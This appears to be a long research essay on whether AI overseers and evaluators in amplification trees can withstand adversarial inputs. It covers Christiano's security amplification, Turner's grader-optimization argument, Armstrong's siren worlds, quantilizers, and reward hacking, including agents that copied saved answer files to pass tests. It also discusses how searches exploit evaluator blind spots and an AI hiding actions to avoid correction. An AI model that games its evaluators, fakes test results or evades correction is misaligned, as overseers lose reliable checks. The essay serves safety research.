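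He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random queries (about 27 bits) to contain no attack, and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). These are his intuitions rather than measurements, and he did not know where between them attacks would begin to appear. If the lower figure is right, a blind search over a million candidates has at most about a 1 percent chance of finding an attack on a single unaided person. But this estimate covers only inputs that make a person stop cooperating. An internal search can also fool its evaluator with inputs that make an honest engineer overrate a bridge, and those are surely much more common.

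A node that is to stay within such limits can see very little. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's work tended to confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, limited set and passes everything else along unread. Saunders worked out what the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible inputs would allow:

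- 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades
- 10 to 38 words of typical English
- 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000
- 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters

Such tight limits let developers check the overseer thoroughly. With high bandwidth, one corrupted copy can pass the attack on to others, and a larger tree has more copies that might go wrong. With low bandwidth, someone could in principle write down the overseer's response to every permitted input and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

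Christiano thought such a tree could at least classify images. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, supports that claim by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and continues down to smaller details. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same steps in reverse. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, but they show how a judgement about a whole picture might rest on tiny observations.

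Saunders became more nervous about the approach after working through the low-bandwidth version, which requires people to decide in advance how to divide up tasks, including hard philosophical ones. A high-bandwidth overseer could often rely on good sense instead.

### Three attacks on a node

Christiano tried meta-execution on three imaginary weaknesses to judge whether it makes attacks harder. He was looking for an obstruction, a kind of weakness that is as easy to exploit after amplification as before.

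The first is a magic phrase. Suppose a node fails badly whenever it reads, or even thinks of, the words "not playing solitaire". The tree's defense has to work without knowledge of the phrase, because a real attacker may be smarter than the defenders. Under meta-execution, no node reads the whole phrase. One node holds a list of pointers, each to another node that has seen a single word. The node with the list can build a meaning such as "[x] does not satisfy [y]" without assembling the text.

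The nodes could still produce the phrase themselves later. Christiano would have them vary their wording at random, so an attacker would have to arrange a situation in which they are likely to use those exact words anyway, which seems much harder than typing the phrase. The phrase may also come up by accident in a long computation, and he relies on reliability amplification to make such random failures rarer. He does not try to protect a node that fails on a common phrase such as "one more", because that node was never secure enough to start with. Not every node has to handle single letters, since one step of amplification can split a message into sentences and the next can split sentences into words.

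This case is fairly convincing, mostly because the danger lies in the wording and the meaning survives without it. An unreasonably compelling argument, by contrast, persuades a node of something false. Reading it one word at a time does not remove the danger, because some node still has to evaluate the argument.

Christiano would have nodes evaluate an argument's structure. A node asks whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], gets an answer, and then asks whether a chain of such answers should convince anyone. If a bad argument still seems convincing, a single step may be faulty, and another level of amplification can break that step down. Or the node may be wrong about whether the whole chain should persuade it. It can then examine a more abstract description of its own evaluation, but the argument might be built to survive that inspection and every later one.

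Such an argument would be a fixed point. Finding an attack would never be harder than finding this argument, however many times the developers amplified the system. Christiano found it very hard to imagine a plausible example. He also doubted that "unreasonably" is the right word for an argument that still convinces people after they have examined all their reasons for believing it.

That doubt is reasonable in philosophy but less so for bridges. If every node believes that any wind-tunnel test shows a deck to be safe, every node will endorse the argument for the flimsy bridge at each level of abstraction, and the bridge will still fall down. An internal search can fool the evaluator with any argument whose error the nodes cannot detect, even if the argument is not absurd on reflection.

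The last case is a broken intuition. Some judgements may be impossible to split into smaller ones, such as a person's response to a question that takes 20 seconds to consider. Most of these responses may be sound while a few are badly wrong. In Christiano's example, somebody freaks out over a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could build an argument that depends on that response.

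The nodes around the faulty one can randomly vary the details of the question, examine it abstractly for signs that intuition will be unreliable, compare the responses to a range of similar questions, and treat any one response as only part of the evidence. Random variation might well expose the blind spot in the bridge tree. If the strength node's grade falls sharply whenever the summary omits the wind-tunnel test of a different deck, another node can detect a problem. If an intuition passes every such check, Christiano is again unsure why anyone should call it a weakness, and the objection about the bridge applies again.

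He presented this as informal reasoning and proposed testing it with people acting as nodes. Researchers could compare abstract evaluation of arguments with direct evaluation, or see whether a group can reach decisions without any member encountering a chosen idea, even when an adversary writes the inputs. His own experiments with meta-execution in a programming project made him more optimistic, though he was ambivalent about its short-term practical use. A reader who had found one passing reference in three years later asked why people rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more.

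### Corrigible nodes in an incorrigible group

The argument so far protects only individual nodes, and Christiano named two ways in which a group of corrigible nodes could still become incorrigible.

One is the selection among ideas that Christiano also mentioned in the debate over Yudkowsky's critique. The winning ideas may come to act like powerful agents with their own aims. One critic pictured an attacker planting ideas in people's AI assistants that lead, many rounds later, to a communist revolution. Christiano thought this problem could probably be solved, because security and reliability amplification work on groups as well as individuals. But he found the subject confusing and said the field lacked the tools to analyze it.

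The other is that nodes may set off harmful optimization by asking innocent questions. Suppose a node asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Because the description is only approximate, the behavior that fits it best may include stopping the user from interfering, since a correction would lower the behavior's score against the description. Christiano later said that asking the second question would never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization. He would have the node ask what it should do, given its best guess about the user's values, because that leaves room for checking with the user.

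Internal search has the same structure. The judge's grade only approximates what the city wants, and the root still asks for whichever design scores highest, however secure the judge is. Christiano accepted that security amplification does not solve this second problem. The people who guide the nodes have to know which kinds of optimization are dangerous and avoid them, and he thought good sense would not be enough. He was counting on progress in the theory of corrigibility.

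### What small inputs cost

Restricting a node to small inputs may protect it, but it also makes the node less able to judge. Wei Dai developed this objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), starting with the example of translation. Good translators cannot explain how they translate. Their skill lies in connections in the brain that work only when they read a whole sentence. If no node sees the whole sentence, the group cannot use that skill.

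Christiano accepts this loss. He would keep splitting tasks even if the final system knew no French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond to only the billion most common queries (about 30 bits). The system would learn other skills from outside sources, including human experts.

Wei Dai mainly argued that people understand requests and know how to be helpful in the same way, without being able to explain how. To help someone, they draw on a sense of what people are like, guess what that person means, and weigh the request against that person's other wishes. Nodes that see only fragments would take instructions too literally and misread ambiguous ones without noticing. Learning these skills from outside experts brings back the original dilemma, because large inputs could corrupt the expert, while small ones would not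 capture enough of the skill.

Christiano called this "reasonable but not decisive". He separated failures of competence from failures of corrigibility. If an AI hacks a bank because its owner asked for money, and does not realize the owner would object, it has made a bad mistake but is not working against the owner. It becomes incorrigible if it hides the hack to avoid being corrected. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that contains no harmful optimization and gets better at understanding people as the group grows. He thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 percent chance it will use an explicit core that people understand, and that otherwise it will use a messier one learned from humans.

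This is a fair reply about betrayal, but an evaluator of search results also has to be competent. A well-meaning judge who understands little about bridges will have more blind spots than an expert who reads the whole proposal, and the search will select for proposals that exploit them. One participant in the discussion thought that well-informed nodes could be capable but corruptible, and tightly restricted nodes safe but incapable, and was unsure whether any level in between would be both safe and capable enough. Wei Dai also wondered what such restricted people would contribute if they were just carrying out an algorithm that somebody could program directly. Christiano answered that even with small inputs, people can do much more than hand-written rules can, and that amplification can make a very slow algorithm practical.

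### Evaluators that know what the search knows

In his later essay *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks for a question-answering system A that is better informed than any computation C that is somewhat simpler than A. If C is the search that proposes bridges, and it has found a rule that predicts which decks will fail, then A must be able to work out everything the rule implies about a new deck. Such an evaluator would therefore detect any hidden flaw that the search had information about.

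The formal condition compares A's estimates with those one could reasonably attribute to C. An outside observer must expect A's estimate of any quantity to be right on average, even after learning what both A and C believe. If A puts a bridge's chance of collapse at 10 percent and C puts it at 1 percent, the observer should believe 10 percent. So if C plans to trick A, the observer does not expect the plan to succeed.

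Christiano anticipated the objection that anyone who tries enough computations may find one that tricks A, even if each was unlikely to do so. He would therefore require the evaluator to be better informed than the whole process, including the selection. In the search over 1,024 designs, the evaluator would have to take into account that the winner had the highest grade of the 1,024. This is probably the best reply, because it requires the evaluator to become better informed as the search grows.

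The condition describes what a good evaluator would do but does not show how to build one. It also depends on what the observer knows, and guarantees only that the observer will not expect a trick to work. Christiano doubted that people who read arbitrarily complex inputs could meet it, and again imagined limiting them to a small set of inputs on which they behave reasonably. Even then, he wrote, a team might behave badly "in some exotic corners of the input space", so security might require further measures. Limiting the inputs also removes some of what people know, so the system can no longer be better informed than an observer who still has that knowledge. Christiano would judge the system from the standpoint of someone with equally limited knowledge. He recognized that this comes close to begging the question, because someone must still decide whether that standpoint is good enough.

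## The case for changing the search instead of the evaluator

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how secure the evaluators in a tree can become. Some researchers would rather not depend on the answer, so they would change what the system searches for, or how hard it searches, to make the evaluators' errors matter less. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives some reason to expect this to work. A main system is more likely to exploit a helper (a model that trains or checks it) if the helper supplies its training signal than if the helper's output has little to do with its goal. In the best case, designers using iterated amplification might control the optimization pressure well enough to avoid adversarial inputs.

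### Wanting a good grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to building any agent whose goal is to earn a high grade. In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), which restates an argument from an earlier essay with Garrett Baker, Turner imagines a diamond-making AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how many diamonds each one would produce. Suppose training works perfectly, so that the actor wants only to propose plans with high grades, as its designers intended. If a plan that confuses the grader would earn a higher grade than any plan that makes diamonds, the actor will prefer the confusing plan. Its goal therefore leads it to look for the grader's mistakes. Turner calls this design grader-optimization.

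Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could make him either an "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well. The two would act alike at first. But as evaluation-child learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly better marks to plans that keep her son near the gym. With superhuman intelligence, he might find a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard that makes his model of her return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child would have no reason to look for such a pattern, even if he were just as clever.

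Turner thinks that calling this "Goodhart" hides an important difference between having a slightly wrong goal and having the goal of high evaluations. If the designers wanted white diamonds, a person fanatical about pink ones has a slightly wrong goal, but a superintelligent version of that person would still make diamonds. Turner expects that a superintelligent AI with the goal of high diamond evaluations would not make any.

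An agent can use grades without aiming at them. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is using a grade to have fun. They would be a grader-optimizer only if their goal were to find the plan they would rate most highly, in which case a plan they overrated would still count as a success. Turner also excludes grades used only in training from grader-optimization. Rewarding an agent for touching a diamond will change how it behaves, but the agent need not end up wanting the reward.

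Turner wants researchers to give up approval-based amplification, among other schemes, at least if the trained agent is supposed to ultimately care about the amplified overseer's ratings. He advises against trying to save it with more graders or smarter ones. He is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Turner thinks the common hope that judging a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs the plan to exploit it.

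One of Turner's examples is close to Christiano's proposal. In it, amplified humans spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. Turner argues that the space of possible plans is so large that it must contain one that impairs them all and makes them stop early and report a huge number. Wei Dai replied that a careful evaluator would spend the first 4,999 years improving itself and its AI helpers, then return an error code if the plan still seemed unsafe to read. Turner answered that any procedure that wasn't perfectly robust would get hacked.

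The design would bother him even if the grader were secure, because two parts of one system would work against each other. He quotes a comparison with a toaster that has one element to heat the toast and a tiny refrigerator to cool it.

Turner allows some exceptions. An agent that chooses from a very small set of actions has few ways to mislead anyone, though he expects trouble once an action can be a three-paragraph description in English. Hubinger pointed out that nobody can fool a grader that gives full marks to one specified plan and zero to everything else. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to cases where the agent has to find a plan that people could not have specified themselves. Most of amplification's questions are of this kind, so his claim still applies to them.

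In the bridge tree, the argument applies most clearly to a proposer trained to aim for high grades from the judge. It would study the strength node and learn to cite irrelevant wind-tunnel tests. The argument applies less clearly to a proposer that just writes 1,024 honest designs for the root to choose from, since no part of that tree aims for high grades. The flimsy bridge will still probably win, because the root keeps the highest-scoring design. Turner recognizes this milder problem but considers it tolerable for a person comparing three research projects, who may occasionally make a serious mistake but probably not a fatal one.

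### Can value-child compete?

In the comments on Turner's first essay, one critic argued that planning, meaning generating several plans and picking the best by some measure, may be too useful to give up. It could be an important part of powerful AI systems, and the critic said that nobody has an algorithm that can safely replace it. Unless people can agree not to build systems that plan, somebody will have to make planning safe, and the critic thought that planning against a better measure was the only approach remotely close to working. Turner said he did not want to avoid planning itself. He also said that a value-child with bad values would still kill you, and admitted that he had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without the risks.

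Wei Dai raised the concern that, all else equal, a developer whose AI searches for the highest-scoring plan should outcompete one whose AI doesn't. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every possible plan wastes effort defending its judgement against the most manipulative ones. A sensible agent would decide what to think about next and avoid thinking about plans likely to trick it.

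Wei Dai objected that such an agent still picks the best of the plans it does consider. People already plan this way, yet often fall for scams and invent cults. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else was optimizing the bad idea to win converts. Wei Dai thought many strange ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner said this made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed, though he did not think it affected his point about agents that aim at grades.

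Wei Dai then asked whether an AI as capable as human society would have to search as much as society does. The question is especially relevant to amplification because a tree is a kind of society. A million nodes that each considered three plans would consider three million in total. If each level passes up only the plans it rates highest, the tree as a whole searches hard even though no single node does.

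Rohin Shah doubted that value-child avoids the problem. Whoever instills the values will have imperfect ways of checking the result. Suppose an AI that wants to make diamonds discovers a cheaper process that leaves some impurities. It has to decide whether the product still counts as diamond, and a very efficient producer will keep running into cases like this. From the designers' point of view, the AI is searching for things that satisfy its idea of a diamond but not theirs.

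Another commenter answered that an AI that wants diamonds has a reason to protect its idea of them. It might refuse to accept 99.9 percent purity until it had found a way to stop itself lowering the standard later. A grader-optimizer, the commenter argued, would instead welcome a mistake that raised its score. Shah accepted that the two designs differ, but found it unclear which was easier to get right. He also thought graders had the advantage of letting designers postpone hard questions about values. If it is uncertain whether diamonds or sapphires are better, an evaluator can give a high score to a plan that would help settle the question, whereas someone training an AI to want diamonds has to choose diamonds in advance.

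Turner's argument is convincing about an actor that understands its evaluator and wants only a high grade, but much less convincing as a reason to abandon amplification. Shah expects most systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals even if developers train them with amplification, so the tree's grades could shape a model without becoming its goal. Turner's alternative also needs a reliable way to instill values. When a commenter asked how the mother could produce value-child, Turner said he did not know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible because some people care about working hard. Good values also would not remove the honest mistakes that a large search turns up.

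### Siren worlds and safe search sizes

A designer can also search less, which helps regardless of what the proposer wants. Stuart Armstrong argued for this in 2014 with a thought experiment about a secretly evil AI. People let it only design future worlds, and they inspect the designs before choosing one. The AI designs a world that looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering in details too complicated for anyone to examine. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

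An unlimited search through possible worlds will find a siren world, if one is possible, even without the evil AI. It will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which need not hide any evil but are optimized entirely to impress the inspector. He compares two superintelligences whose worlds an observer will score for happiness. One looks after people who are happy and live as they choose. The other controls humanlike puppets and can make each of them appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher, because happy people do not show their happiness all the time.

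Adding more layers of inspection doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a summary score filters the worlds, an automated check examines the survivors, and a person looks at the last few. The search will then favor worlds that score well on the summary, pass the check and appeal to the person. The bridge judge and its three advisers form a similar set of tests.

Armstrong would accept a good world instead of looking for the one that scores best. A search over a thousand random worlds would almost certainly miss the siren worlds, but it would also miss anything worth having, so he guesses that finding a good one might take a trillion. His example in the comments has one acceptable world in 10^100 and one siren or marketing world in 10^120. If the search draws worlds at random, the chances are as follows.

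| Worlds searched | Selection pressure, at most | Chance of finding an acceptable world | Chance of finding a deceptive world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^99 | 329 bits | 10% | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^100 | 332 bits | 63% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^102 | 339 bits | over 99.99% | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^119 | 395 bits | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 10^121 | 402 bits | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Armstrong suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102 worlds. A search of any size from there up to about 10^118 would almost certainly find an acceptable world, with at most a 1 percent chance of also finding a deceptive one, which would score highest.

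The range of workable search sizes is this wide only because Armstrong assumed that acceptable worlds are 10^20 times as common as deceptive ones. In the bridge tree, one design in 500 is flimsy and overrated. If one in ten is good, a search over 30 designs has a 96 percent chance of finding a good one and a 6 percent chance of finding a flimsy one. Some cities might accept that risk for a first draft. If only one in 5,000 is good, flimsy designs are ten times as common as good ones, and no search size is likely to find a good design without also finding a flimsy one. The range therefore tends to disappear on the hard questions that amplification is for, where good answers are rare. Choosing a safe search size also requires an estimate of how many candidates fool the evaluator, which the evaluator can't provide because it doesn't recognize those candidates.

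Another commenter, Lumifer, suggested taking the first world that passes inspection, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own approach. With his numbers, the first world to pass has about a one in 10^20 chance of being deceptive, however long the search takes. So the search no longer needs an upper limit on its size, just as it doesn't when a judge can only accept or reject. But someone still has to set a passing grade that ordinary good answers can reach.

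Armstrong also suggested searching only realistic worlds. Suppose people face 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect the future of humanity. These lead to about 33 million possible worlds, which is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance. Because the decisions matter, at least one of these worlds is fairly likely to be acceptable. This fails if any of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimizes for passing inspection.

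One reader questioned why a world with a very high inspection score should be worse than an ordinary acceptable one. If score and true value are unrelated among acceptable worlds, choosing the top scorer is no worse on average than choosing at random. The reader thought Armstrong might be assuming that the random choice favors plausible worlds. Plausible worlds come about partly because people work towards things they value, so they may be good in ways the inspection does not measure. This seems right, and suggests that where the candidates come from matters as much as how many there are.

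### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer starts from a source of candidates that people already trust. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximizes expected utility. The quantilizer is the best-known example of soft optimization, a family of methods that limit how hard a system pursues its measure of success.

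A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution γ, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, so if q is 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer.

The safety guarantee follows from the fact that a quantilizer only discards part of the distribution and scales up the rest. Let γ(a) be the original probability of action a and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The discarded actions now have zero probability, and the others are at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

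P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing from γ. The limit is ten times that baseline when q is 0.1 and a hundred times when q is 0.01. It holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, and even if the evaluator is wrong about any of them.

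Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee gets a higher expected score. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and all the harm comes from that action, the method breaks the limit. A method that keeps to the limit for every possible pattern of harm therefore cannot raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. Within that constraint, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it raises the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by the full factor until those probabilities sum to 1.

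*Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking an apple from a heap with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten, but searching for the most extreme apple might leave only bad ones to choose from.

In the bridge tree, γ could be the designs that the proposer writes when nobody asks it to search. Suppose that the flimsy designs always get the highest grades and that the other designs follow the assumptions from the earlier calculation for 16 and 1,024 candidates.

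| How the root chooses | Chance of a flimsy bridge | True quality otherwise, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| One design at random | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 20% | 1.9 |
| Best of 1,024 | 87% | 2.3 |

Choosing from the top tenth gives about half the improvement of the full search with a small fraction of its risk. But at q = 0.002 the flimsy designs would fill the entire top fraction, and the quantilizer would always choose one. *Embedded Agency* warns that a designer can keep lowering q and see performance improve until the system fails, possibly without warning.

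Keeping the best of N designs puts the same upper limit on the chance of choosing a flimsy one as a quantilizer with q = 1/N does, so the root's original search was already a rough quantilizer. But with 1,024 candidates and one flimsy design in 500, that limit is above 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution γ. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests getting γ from a language model trained on human text and prompted to answer as a good person would. But the model may instead imitate somebody who only thinks they are good. As q gets smaller, the system selects less typical outputs, and might eventually select one from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. A commenter added that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden harm each action can do, and the author doubted that useful limits exist.

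Taylor also warned that ordinary human actions may have large good and bad effects that happen to cancel out. If so, a quantilizer could multiply the expected harm without multiplying the benefit.

Another commenter pointed out that a very accurate model of a single person might predict one answer with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer nothing to choose from. An amplification tree consists of copies, so a thousand proposers might all submit the same bridge. Designers would have to add variety deliberately, and could then no longer claim that the result is exactly what a trusted person would do.

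### Quantilizing at every level

A tree makes many choices, and the guarantee weakens each time one builds on another. Suppose a node picks from the top fraction q of its candidates, and the node above treats that node's output as its own distribution and picks from the top fraction q again. After the first choice, no answer is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. After the second, none is more than 1/q² times as likely. After d levels,

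P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q^d,

and the limit on expected harm is (1/q)^d times the baseline.

In a tree with six levels and q = 0.1 at each, every node looks cautious because it never picks from less than the top tenth. But the limit for the whole tree is a million times the baseline, or about 20 bits of selection pressure. If the baseline chance of a disastrous answer is one in a billion, the limit is one in a thousand. If the baseline is one in a million, the limit is 100 percent. To keep the whole tree within a factor of ten, each level would have to select very weakly, picking from roughly the top 68 percent.

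This is a worst case, in which every level favors the same harmful answer. A shared blind spot could cause that, while evaluators with unrelated errors might remove one another's mistakes. The limit holds in either case because it requires no assumptions about the evaluators.

The same multiplication can occur when the choices are separate. Taylor considers two games in which a player says a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. With q at one eighth, a system that quantilizes each game separately picks both numbers from the top eighth, which makes those pairs 64 times as likely as under random play. If it instead ranks the pairs and picks from the top eighth, no pair becomes more than eight times as likely.

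The difference matters only if harm comes from combinations of choices. If each choice does its own damage and the damage adds up, the total is at most 1/q times the baseline. Taylor gives an example where the combination causes the harm. A trading AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and another computer records each decision as a 0 or a 1. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. Each trade is harmless on its own and at most twice as likely as it would be under a coin flip, but together the trades could form the code of a hostile AI. The example is odd, but an amplification tree also combines its nodes' small answers into a larger one, which may even be a program.

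A designer could avoid the multiplication by running the whole tree many times without any internal search and quantilizing only the final answers. A single factor of 1/q would then apply to the whole tree. With q at 0.1, this takes at least ten runs of the tree for each answer, and people would have to trust the tree's ordinary output as well as a single node's.

A quantilizer may also delegate to an agent that optimizes harder than it does. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. MIRI is more hopeful, because a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under γ. But nodes in an amplification tree delegate all the time. If people in the nodes' position would ordinarily ask a helper for "the best of a thousand designs", that request is common under γ, and quantilizing does little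 to prevent it.

### What weaker search costs

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing may not offer much advantage. A system that draws a single answer from the distribution of answers good people would give is about as capable as a good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in that distribution. Lowering q makes both more likely but takes more samples. At q = 0.001, each answer takes about a thousand samples, which provide only 10 bits of selection. The essay suggests that developers would probably do better to train a larger model for longer.

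A commenter defended quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers, useful where the distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worried more about an unsafe distribution than about the trade-off, and suggested that training a second model on the filtered answers, which is close to what distillation already does, might reduce the computation needed for sampling.

For hard problems, the trade-off may be unavoidable. If the proposer finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, the system must select from roughly the top millionth of its output to produce one reliably. The guarantee then allows a millionfold increase in harm. That increase is acceptable if harmful answers are far rarer than correct ones, or if a separate check catches them, but the quantilizer cannot ensure either.

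Some of the difficulty is practical. *Quantilization*, a reference entry, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI called the idea cool but said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. In 2026, researchers tested some more practical ways to make search robust.

Turner's approach could preserve more capability, because value-child can plan as cleverly as he likes for things he cares about. But designers could no longer postpone questions of value, and they still need a method for instilling the right values. Armstrong's approach needs no new training method, but it would miss any answer too rare for a small search to find.

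With amplification, weak search might sacrifice less capability. If the nodes can split a hard question into easy ones, an ordinary answer to each will usually be good enough, and the tree will need very little selection. Weak search sacrifices the most where decomposition fails, as with the flashes of insight that Christiano suggested replacing with a brute-force search over guesses. Without that search, the tree may be unable to answer the question.

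## How internal search differs from ordinary reward hacking

In ordinary reward hacking, a model scores well on a measure without doing the task its developers intended. Models often learn this in training, because if a model sometimes passes a check without doing the work, rewarding it for passing makes the shortcut more common. A model can also find a shortcut while working on a single task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents assigned to analyze commercial contracts. They found saved answer files in their workspace, copied out the expected text and passed all 47 test cases. When they could no longer reach the files, they passed 68 percent.

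Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan tested leading models across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result, a rate of 11 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

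These benchmarks test whether a finished model has a habit of cheating, but internal search can select for the evaluator's errors without one. The flimsy bridge wins because the root keeps the highest-graded of 1,024 designs, and it would still win if every node were a model with a cheating rate of zero.

### Four differences

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes reward hacking during training from reward hacking at inference, when a model's weights stay fixed but its answers change in response to feedback. Internal search acts at inference, whereas ordinary reward hacking is learned in training.

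| | Reward hacking learned in training | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the optimization | The training algorithm, which makes high-scoring behavior more likely | A node that requests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest grade |
| When it acts | Over many examples, usually before release | While the system answers one question |
| Who can stop it | Developers, who can change the reward or end the run | The node that requested the search, or designers who change its instructions |
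| Whether the result persists | Yes, in the model's weights | Only in that answer, unless something stores it |

Training can also shift a model's outputs further than search can. Keeping the best of 1,024 designs makes no design more than 1,024 times as likely, but training has no such built-in limit. Over many updates, it can turn an answer the model would almost never have given into its usual one.

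Internal search can do as much damage as ordinary reward hacking even when it changes the system's outputs less, because the damage depends on whether the optimization moves towards the evaluator's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and an evaluator that gives full marks to one of them. A large change that moves most of the probability to a different output cuts the overrated one's share from 33 to 15 percent. A much smaller change towards the overrated output raises its share to 40 percent. Even a short search can move towards the evaluator's errors if they are common enough.

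### Wei Dai and Christiano on search by the overseer

Wei Dai and Christiano argued about this difference in the comments on an essay by Christiano about designing rewards. Wei Dai asked why Christiano and Ought, a research group working on similar schemes, planned to use reinforcement learning for distillation instead of having the model imitate the amplified system. The worry, as in the exchange with William_S, was that training would eventually find and exploit any security hole in the evaluator. Researchers had trained agents on learned rewards in Atari games and motor-control tasks without running into this problem. Wei Dai suspected that they had used too little computation to find the holes, in which case the good results would not last as training scaled up.

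Christiano moved away from imitation because a model may be unable to copy an amplified system exactly. As developers repeat amplification, the system will eventually become too capable for the model to reproduce. Imitation can then give the model the wrong incentives, whereas a grade rewards it for doing as well as it can.

He suggested keeping the trained model close to an attempted imitation, rather like a quantilizer, to limit the exploitation of security holes. He thought this would be tricky but might help. His "bigger concern" was that designers would have to fix the holes anyway, for two reasons.

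One reason was competition. He wrote that searching over many actions for the action a with the highest evaluator score, Q(a), is a pretty good algorithm, and that a system has to be able to use it while answering questions if it is to keep up with its rivals. The other reason was that amplification optimizes even without reinforcement learning. The people in the nodes already compare options and pick good ones, and amplification multiplies whatever optimization they do.

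Wei Dai replied that a search run by the overseer, or by a model standing in for the overseer, is probably safer than the search that training performs. The overseer knows the particular question, so it can decide how many candidates to test and try to avoid generating any that might trigger a flaw in Q. Training is "dumb" by comparison, because its designers have to choose the safety constraints ahead of time and apply them to every situation.

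The root of an amplification tree could use this freedom well. It can safely request a million attempts at proving a mathematical theorem if a proof checker will test the answers, and request only 30 attempts at a question about a bridge if the judge relies on rough impressions. A training algorithm would ordinarily treat both questions alike.

But the root can only allow for weaknesses it can recognize. It may correctly trust proof checkers more than impressions of bridges, yet fail to detect that an irrelevant wind-tunnel test makes the strength node overrate a design. Its discretion therefore helps mainly with known weaknesses, which are the ones designers least need help with. Competition also discourages restraint, since a root that requests 30 designs will often lose to one that requests 1,000 and happens to get a sound one.

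Training is also less rigid than it was when Wei Dai wrote. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a method that adds new penalties during training. A language model periodically reviews a sample of the trained model's answers for bad behavior that the reward seems to encourage and writes penalties for it, which a judge then applies to every answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward alone kept raising the score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and gave better results. This narrows the advantage that Wei Dai claimed for the overseer, though the penalties still cover only behavior the language model detects.

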